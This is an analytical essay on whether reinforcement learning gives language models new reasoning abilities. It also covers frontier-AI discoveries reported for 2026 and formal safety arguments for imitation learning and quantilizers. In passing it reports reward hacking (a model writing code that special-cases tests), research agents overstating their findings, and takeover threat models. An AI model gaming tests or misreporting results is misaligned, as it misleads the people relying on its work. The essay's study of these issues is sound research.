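Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by allowing each model many attempts at each problem. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

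pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts will fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so its pass@100 on that problem is about 87%. Its pass@100 on a benchmark is the average across the benchmark's problems.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their outcome-trained versions in mathematics, and ran similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

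For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance to 50% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 25%, but its average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%.

To check that the base models were not just guessing, the team also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved. They concluded that outcome training helps a model find solutions it could already produce. In this comparison, more testimony expanded what the model could do, while outcome training did not. A student model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, a method called distillation, did better than its base model at every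 number of attempts.

Later experiments with small models often had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before outcome training and right afterwards. The base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4%.

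If outcome training only makes likely solutions more likely (sharpening), other methods might give the same benefit without that training. Lowering the temperature was enough to make the small chess models outperform their sources. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the chess researchers, tried something similar with whole solutions. They sampled from a base model with four billion parameters, raising each solution's probability to the fourth power. On a fairly easy benchmark, this recovered about 18% of the gain from outcome training. On problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, it brought no consistent gain. These results are not conclusive evidence against sharpening, because the method only approximates the intended probabilities and also left more AIME solutions without a final answer.

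Outcome training had raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, but inserting that word by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. Training seems to have changed which words the model chose at particular moments.

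With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The combination also required running both models at every step. The trained model's choices apparently helped in ways that its own pass@256 did not show.

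### Why pass@k can't settle the dispute

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. With a 1.2% chance of success on each attempt, a model would fail 256 times in a row about 5% of the time. Success after many attempts may also be luck. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Reading the model's reasoning helps rule out lucky guesses, but people can only do that for a small number of problems.

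A high pass@k is also useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer. A researcher with an answer key can do this easily, but someone with an unsolved problem and 100 conflicting answers, two of them right, is not much better off than before. For that person, raising the success rate from 2% to 50% may turn a useless system into a useful one, even if the system could already produce every correct solution.

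In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that more training on problems a model already sometimes solves can make its solutions less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%, and more training on it can't raise that figure. In their experiment, the model trained on the same 7,500 or so problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

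Despite that decline, Chen and colleagues found that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, though a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The team then trained a model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed. They gave each failure a reward of −1 without comparing attempts within a group, so training made the failed solutions less likely even though there was no successful one to copy. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks.

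*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern. At 512 attempts, a model trained with GRPO did worse than its base model on both benchmarks, but a model that learned only from rejected answers did better. The loss of range that Yue and colleagues observed therefore seems to depend partly on how researchers use the verdicts.

### When training builds something new

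There is a mathematical argument that outcome training has a limit. It can only reinforce solutions that the model produces, so it will never reinforce a solution with a probability of exactly zero. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that the usual algorithms make no progress if the base model never gives a correct answer.

A solution can be very unlikely without being impossible, and training changes the probabilities. Suppose that a solution needs five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the solution once in 100,000 attempts on average, so even 1,024 attempts would give it only about a 1% chance. If it can practise the steps separately on easier problems until it gets each right 90% of the time, it will complete the solution on 59% of its attempts. That is more than an increase in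 reliability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed something like this in a setting where they could check every step. They invented rules for shortening strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a". They trained a small model from scratch on examples, then had it reduce longer strings to a single target letter. The model got a reward if it reached the target in the right format, even if some of its steps broke the rules. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit.

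The base model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After outcome training, the model could solve problems in those groups within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts such as turning "bae" straight into "a", which combines the two rules above. These shortcuts became common only after thousands of rounds of training, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the effect.

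The researchers gave another copy of the model the same problems and checks, but trained it to imitate its own successful attempts. At first it improved faster than the model trained with GRPO, but then it stopped improving. Successful attempts can contain invalid steps, and it copied those too. The GRPO model also learned from failed attempts, where invalid steps were more common, so it learned to avoid many of those steps.

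The team repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They first showed it how to remove one element at a time. They then trained it on outcomes and tested it on four groups of 40 problems that were too long for that method. It solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. The model it started from rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one type of shortcut that its training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

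This is strong evidence that outcome training can sometimes do more than select among solutions the base model can practically produce. The novelty is modest, though, closer to that of a useful lemma than a new axiom. The problems were hard because of the length limit, and a base model with a higher limit could have tried the slow method.

Other studies find that models don't always combine skills so readily. In *OMEGA* (2025), outcome training often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but the models mostly failed when a problem needed two of those skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model learned to solve chains of three to five problems after seeing demonstrations of chains of two. Without those demonstrations, it made no progress, even though it could solve each part separately.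 Models generalized better in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025). They learned to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic, and then managed larger sets of numbers and solutions with unfamiliar structures.

Developers can also generate practice problems automatically. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. When tested on chains of three problems, a model with four billion parameters scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after ordinary outcome training. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. A computer can make many of these problems without anyone supplying new answers, although the original answers came from a conventional problem set.

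Longer training may help too. ProRL, a 2025 project, continued outcome training for thousands of steps, and according to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), its model's reasoning kept improving. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that long training can teach a model to solve problems that its base model fails even after many attempts. Chen and colleagues saw only a small benefit from additional training, but their model trained repeatedly on the same 7,500 problems, and a wider range might have kept it improving.

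The survey of reward modelling suggests a way to reconcile these results. Outcome training mostly improves reliability on problems the base model can already solve, but it may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond those. This fits most of the evidence, including the failures on problems that needed an entirely new strategy. On this account, each round of training also changes which problems are just out of reach, so the original base model's abilities don't set a fixed limit. The experiments mostly involve models with no more than 32 billion parameters and much less outcome training than a leading developer can afford, so they can't show how far repeated training can extend a model's abilities.

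### What makes feedback possible

Outcome training needs a verifier that correctly judges any output the model produces. The rules of Go determine the result of any finished game, and a proof checker can check any formal proof, which is one reason mathematics is prominent among the AI discoveries of 2026. Few subjects have such a reliable verifier. Some developers instead use a model's own judgements as the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that the less independent a reward is of the model, the more any measured improvement depends on what the base model could already do and on weaknesses in the evaluator that the model can exploit.

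Trials also have to be quick and easy to run. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second for three days, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues checked more than a million attempts. By contrast, getting one answer about fish oil took 32 patients and several weeks. The number of trials matters most when success is rare. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail 99.9% of the time.

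A teacher can help a model learn to solve problems beyond its current ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied outcome training. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 in several families of models. The teacher's guidance was new testimony, and outcome training made the model reliable at using it.

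People's everyday use of a system can also provide feedback. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code completion model on corrections by programmers at Tencent Cloud. When the model suggested code, their system waited until the programmer had finished with that part of the file, then used the code left there as the right answer. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model is still imitating code that people chose to keep, although Dong and colleagues call this learning from experience. This code differs from ordinary testimony because the programmers were responding to the model's own suggestions and had good reason to make sure the final code worked.

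Finally, training on outcomes requires a way to measure success. Silver and Sutton suggest rewards based on a user's heart rate, exam results or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. These are proxies for health, learning and a stable climate, and a system may improve the number without improving the thing itself, which is one form of reward hacking. Even an accurate measure may not give useful feedback. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide very precisely, but they have only one atmosphere to experiment on, and a policy can take years to have a visible effect.

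## Discoveries made by frontier systems in 2026

Most of the problems in those experiments had known answers. In 2026, commercial AI systems also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. What each result shows about testimony depends on the information it required. A proof needs only axioms and earlier theorems, which are already published. Deciphering a letter also requires the letter itself. A new protein has to be tested in a laboratory, because nobody can yet be sure from reading alone that it will work.

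### Theorems from published mathematics

In the 3SUM problem, a computer gets a list of n whole numbers and has to decide whether any three add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, looks for two others that cancel it, which takes about n² steps. Nobody had lowered that exponent in decades of work, and many computer scientists came to assume that nobody could. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network (APSP), which took about n³ steps for n points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms whose exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

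The improvement has no practical use yet. Even without the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead, the list would need more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers before n^1.9992 fell to half of n². The improvement matters because researchers had used the two assumptions as evidence that many other problems were hard.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into questions about multiplying two tables of numbers. One table has N rows and D columns, where D is much smaller than N, and the other has D rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, each of which takes D multiplications to compute. If only N²/√D of the entries matter, computing them one at a time takes about N²√D operations. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole product in slightly more than N² operations, but most of that work goes into entries that aren't needed.

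Coppersmith's method relies on an identity that produces the right answer with fewer multiplications than usual. In 1969, Volker Strassen found one that multiplies a pair of two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can apply such an identity to large blocks of a table, then to smaller blocks inside those, and so on, which creates a tree of small multiplications. The new algorithm follows only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. Skipping the other branches would save too little with most identities, but it saves enough with one that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The total number of operations falls to about N²/D^0.063, less than one per entry of the full product.

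An internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's model, found the algorithm while working on open problems in the theory of cryptography that an Anthropic employee had given it. One involved constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. Claude's task was to check and improve the constructions, but it developed a fast algorithm for the related problem instead. The session produced 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out more of its consequences. Finally, an Anthropic model checked their main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

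The ingredients had been in print for years. The two computer scientists had tried a similar approach themselves, using a later identity, without success. A follow-up paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), cites eight works besides theirs, all published between 1981 and 2024. The belief that the problem was hard was also widespread in the literature, so Claude had to depart from the consensus, which Shalyt and colleagues thought a model's training discourages. However, a faster algorithm is easier to accept than a revolutionary theory, because anyone with the expertise can check it.

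In November, models from two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that, for ordinary numbers, no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation.

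OpenAI released its proof about four hours after Anthropic's. The Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) says that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at important steps. It also says that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. The overlap suggests that the literature already contained some of the ideas needed for a proof, but it could also arise because the two companies' models probably learned from much the same text by similar methods.

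An internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem in December. A rotation of ordinary space moves most points but maps its own axis to itself. The problem is whether something similar is true of every linear rule for moving the points of a Hilbert space (an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles), provided the rule never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor. Such a rule would have to keep at least one smaller flat slice of the space inside itself, and Claude constructed one that keeps none. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate proof checkers accepted the Lean version. It also confirms that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not just the broader family of Banach spaces, where mathematicians already had counterexamples.

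People were more involved in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which concerns where a certain function equals zero. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for months. On November 20 he released it as 17 million lines of Lean without a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof therefore relied on a great deal of human testimony, and mathematicians have yet to work out which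 of its ideas are new.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

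The statement being proved needs its own check, because a computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. OpenAI also withdrew three of its 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October because of a sign error.

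Some results depend less on a new idea than on a very long calculation. The former physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to calculate a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory of particles. An amplitude gives the probability of an outcome when particles collide, and each additional loop makes it more precise and much harder to calculate. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, explains that he chose a problem that researchers knew how to solve in principle but that seemed to require too much computation. Claude solved it within about a month.

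All these results go beyond the written record, and none required new observations. They may also go beyond what people could have discovered on their own, since experts had worked on several of the problems for decades, but nobody can rule out that people would have solved them eventually.

### Old ciphers and DNA databases

Other discoveries came from data that people had collected but had not interpreted. The engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours (AFP, 2026, *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

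A model can check its own solution to a long enough cipher without asking anyone. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. Because English is so predictable, each letter of a message provides roughly 3.2 of those bits. After 88/3.2, or about 28 letters, only one key is likely to produce readable text. Military ciphers were usually more complicated and need longer messages, but a key that turns several pages of symbols into sensible French is almost certainly right. The recovered text is lost testimony, since the sender knew in 1809 what the letter said.

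A disputed biological discovery shows how hard it can be to establish what a model found for itself. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The databases resemble Brahe's journal because scientists had recorded the sequences but published nothing about this pattern. The search needed no new measurements, but as of early October nobody knew what the system does, and finding out will probably take laboratory work.

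*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* in September that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

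If Anthropic is right, the agents found something that had not been published, but if the Copenhagen team had already found it, it was something humans could discover too. If Mestre is right about the guidance, part of the discovery came from whoever told the agents where to look. The enzyme system would look the same either way, so no one can tell how much the agents contributed without the instructions and logs from the search.

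In mathematics, too, a result that looks new may already have been published. Novaknown reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. In 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but those answers were also already in print. These cases don't prove copying, because a model might derive a published proof again without having read it. But they show that the listing of a problem as open is weak evidence that nobody has solved it. The risk of overlooking an earlier solution is much smaller for 3SUM or the Riemann hypothesis, because so many experts would have noticed one.

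### Proteins that needed a laboratory test

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

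A success rate of 11% can be useful. If the designs succeed or fail independently, testing 20 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. But designs for the same target may share a fault, which would lower that chance. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug or a diagnostic test.

The experiment supplied information GPT-6.2 did not have. If the model had known which designs would bind, it could have left out the 89% that did not. As with Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, reading and reasoning produced a list of candidates, and measurement identified the good ones. The word "intrinsic" in OpenAI's title also needs qualifying, because specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. Such models typically learn from protein sequences and structures that scientists have measured, so some of the relevant experience came through them.

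### Research tasks that defeated the models

Models have done much worse at some kinds of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's input differs from its training data. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had $3,000 worth of model use for each project, separate credits for experiments, web access and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would for a conference, on a six-point scale. One received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

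The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question on this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' research judgement was much weaker. They proposed ideas similar to those the human researchers had started with, but rejected the most ambitious ones after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who worked on one of the original papers, objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal existed.

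AI reviewers found many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and saw nearly all the same failures.

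Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The human researchers had also spent months on their questions. These problems could explain a narrow rejection, but they don't account well for the agent stopping its exploration after five of its 42 planned hours and leaving most of its money unspent.

The research group Epoch AI ran a test with a more objective score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes asking models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the recent paper describing that technique. Of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 report on the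 test. The models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew about the technique did better but did not fully solve the task.

A lack of feedback can't explain this failure, because the models could run experiments and measure the results. But the comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already worked. The test also covers only that technique, and it doesn't show how many human research teams would have found something as good with the same budget.

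Proofs may suit current models better because a failed step is often easy to spot quickly, whereas a weak experiment can look like evidence against a good idea. That can't be the whole explanation, since nobody told Claude to look for an algorithm when it refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. Claude changed the question and turned out to be right, which is the kind of judgement the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked. One successful session and a handful of failed projects aren't enough to estimate how often models show such judgement.

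### Which part of training made the discoveries possible?

None of these systems is known to be a testimony-only model, and public information about their training is limited. Anthropic describes the models behind the 3SUM, VP ≠ VNP and invariant subspace results as internal research models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed that they use reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) says that OpenAI used it to train o1 to reason. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet says that reinforcement learning taught the model to write code that handled the specific test cases instead of solving the general problem. A model can only learn this if passing tests earns a reward, so Anthropic was using outcome training by then.

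Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model, Luna, but did not mention it in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If one model helps train another, the second may acquire some of what the first learned from outcomes, and an outsider would have no way to tell.

Even a complete description of the training would not show which stage made a discovery possible. In the 3SUM case, pre-training presumably taught Claude about Schönhage's identity. Outcome training may have taught it to keep working productively for 16 million tokens. Tools may have let it test ideas, although the account of the session doesn't mention any. An employee also chose the field and gave Claude the problem. The Riemann hypothesis project also had months of expert guidance, and its Lean code had to pass a checker that gives exact feedback. A testimony-only model connected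 to the same checker might get much further than it could alone, but the checker's feedback would not be testimony.

The written record contained enough information to prove the theorems, so the remaining question is whether training on text alone can give a model enough skill to use it. Small differences in reliability matter greatly in a long proof. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the model never corrects a mistake, raising its accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing the argument from about 0.004% to 37%. Some of the experiments on repeated attempts suggest that outcome training only makes a model more reliable at things its base model could already do. Even if that is true, a discovery might still depend on outcome training.

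The announcements are also a selective sample, because companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures. In August 2026, the Chinese site that later carried 张's report ran a headline about Anthropic's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders can't work out how often the companies' models succeed without knowing how many problems they tried.

The discoveries therefore show that AI systems can go beyond the written record, but not that training on testimony alone is enough. The failures also don't show that reliance on testimony holds models back, since the models that failed at AI research could run experiments and had almost certainly been trained on outcomes too.

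## Formal arguments that imitating humans keeps a system safe

A system that only imitated people might discover less than the leading systems of 2026, but some researchers argue that it would be much safer. They reason that the people it imitates, called demonstrators, rarely cause a catastrophe, so a system that takes each action about as often as they would will rarely cause one either.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a system trained to imitate humans probably won't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Training pushes the system to be indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter say anyone who predicts extinction has to explain carefully how the training would fail.

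The premise that human demonstrators would not cause the harm is hard to dispute for extinction but weaker for lesser harms such as fraud and war, which people do cause. Even if only one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, a system that holds a billion conversations will cause it about 1,000 times.

People's safety record also depends on their limited abilities. Nobody has taken over the world, partly because nobody has been able to. A more capable system would not be limited in this way, even if it wanted the same things as an ordinary person.

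Text is also a biased sample of what people do. Books are full of villains, and hardly anyone writes down the times they decided against doing something harmful. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that many such biases don't shrink as the sample grows. They mainly worry that copying human preferences would confine AI to what interests people, but the statistical point also applies to training on text.

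In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to see itself as the superintelligent AI in a story like this one and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author couldn't write a working plan for taking over the world, so a model imitating that author couldn't either. That is a good reply if the model plans no better than the author, but it is less convincing if the model outperforms the people it imitates.

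### Why a close copy may not be close enough

The premise that the system behaves like people needs to be stated precisely. Suppose no event is more than one percentage point more likely under the imitator than under the human demonstrators. That would be an excellent imitation by most standards, but a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrators could still have about a 1% chance under the imitator.

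Ordinary training does little to correct a model that gives a small probability to an action people never take. If that probability is 1%, the error raises the average cross-entropy loss by only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, and the model could lower its loss far more by predicting punctuation better.

Small errors can also lead to larger ones. Someone who learned by copying a careful driver may never have seen how that driver recovers after drifting off the road. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of a T-step task, and one mistake can throw it off for the rest of the task, the expected number of mistakes can reach about T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, that is about 100 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the imitator recovered immediately.

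A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* attributed a similar argument about language models to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A model describing a chess game might wrongly write that a queen has been captured. Chess books rarely make that mistake, so the model is then continuing text unlike its training data. Others replied that models can notice and correct mistakes, as people do, and that users' prompts are often unlike the training data too. Models have since worked productively for millions of tokens, which shows that errors need not build up until the text becomes nonsense. But it doesn't show that a rare catastrophe would stay rare, which is a much stricter requirement than staying coherent.

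### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator has no recorded behaviour to match in a situation that no demonstrator has faced. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that queries a demonstrator in such situations.

The imitator starts with a list of possible descriptions of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability to every action in every situation. As it watches the demonstrator, it uses Bayes' rule to update its confidence in each description and keeps a shortlist of the most credible ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted description gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator.

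Suppose a car has to brake or swerve, and three descriptions give braking probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%. The imitator brakes with probability 50%, swerves with probability 10% and asks with probability 40%. As it learns which description is right, it drops the others from the shortlist and asks less often.

If the true description is on the shortlist, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Any sequence of actions it takes entirely on its own is therefore no more likely than it would be with the demonstrator in control. But when the imitator asks for help, the demonstrator may choose the same action, which raises that action's total probability. Suppose the demonstrator swerves 10% of the time, and the imitator has a 10% chance of swerving on its own and a 40% chance of asking. The car's total chance of swerving is then 10% plus 40% × 10%,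 or 14%. Over many steps, such increases can multiply.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The result is encouraging, but the imitator had only about half a million descriptions to consider, and one of them was exactly right.

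The general guarantees are much weaker in practice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking add up to a finite number, so it must eventually ask less often. Suppose there are two possible actions, the imitator initially gives the true description a generous 1% of its confidence, and its shortlist is long enough to keep the truth with probability at least 99%. The limit they prove for the sum is then about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, which would let the imitator ask at every step for nearly five quadrillion steps.

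They also prove that an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. With the same settings and 1,000 steps, however, their formula limits the imitator's chance of the event to below 100% only if the demonstrator's chance is less than one in a number with about seven million digits. The actual risk may be far lower than these worst-case limits. The theorems show that safe imitation is possible in principle in a world that never resets after a mistake such as a car crash.

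The proofs also assume that the true demonstrator is on the original list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

### Choosing from the best human actions

An exact imitator of ordinary people is only as useful as they are. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to get more out of imitation while limiting the added risk. Her "quantilizer", described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the actions a person might take by how well they are expected to achieve a goal. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, then picks one at random, in proportion to how likely the person was to take it.

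If b(a) is the probability that the person would take action a, the quantilizer's probability is at most

b(a)/q.

At q = 0.01, a quantilizer chooses from the top 1% of actions, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the system simply imitated humans. An action with a one-in-a-million chance can reach at most one in 10,000. Expected harm can therefore rise at most 100-fold, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves more of the goal.

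Best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n answers and picks the one with the highest score, has a similar limit. The system can pick a harmful answer only if it generates one, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance that a single answer is harmful. If a single answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that best-of-100 sampling picks a harmful answer is at most one in 10,000.

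Both limits apply to a single choice. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes two choices in a row, the probability of a given pair can rise by a factor of 10,000. After three choices the factor is a million, and a one-in-a-million sequence could become certain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences by assuming, in effect, that the hidden harms of separate steps add up. That assumption fails for a plan whose steps are harmful only in combination.

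*When to use quantilization* identifies another gap in the guarantee, which holds when the hidden effects of an action can only be bad. Suppose half of a person's possible actions have huge hidden benefits and the other half have equally huge hidden harms, so the effects cancel out on average. A quantilizer that chooses from the half that scores highest on some visible measure might choose only among the harmful actions. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation (q = 1) keeps a guarantee.

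### What 10 nats allow

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model in a less controlled way than picking from a fixed number of answers. To keep the new model close to the original, developers can penalise its KL divergence from the base model. If P is the new model's distribution and B is the base model's, this is

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/B(x)).

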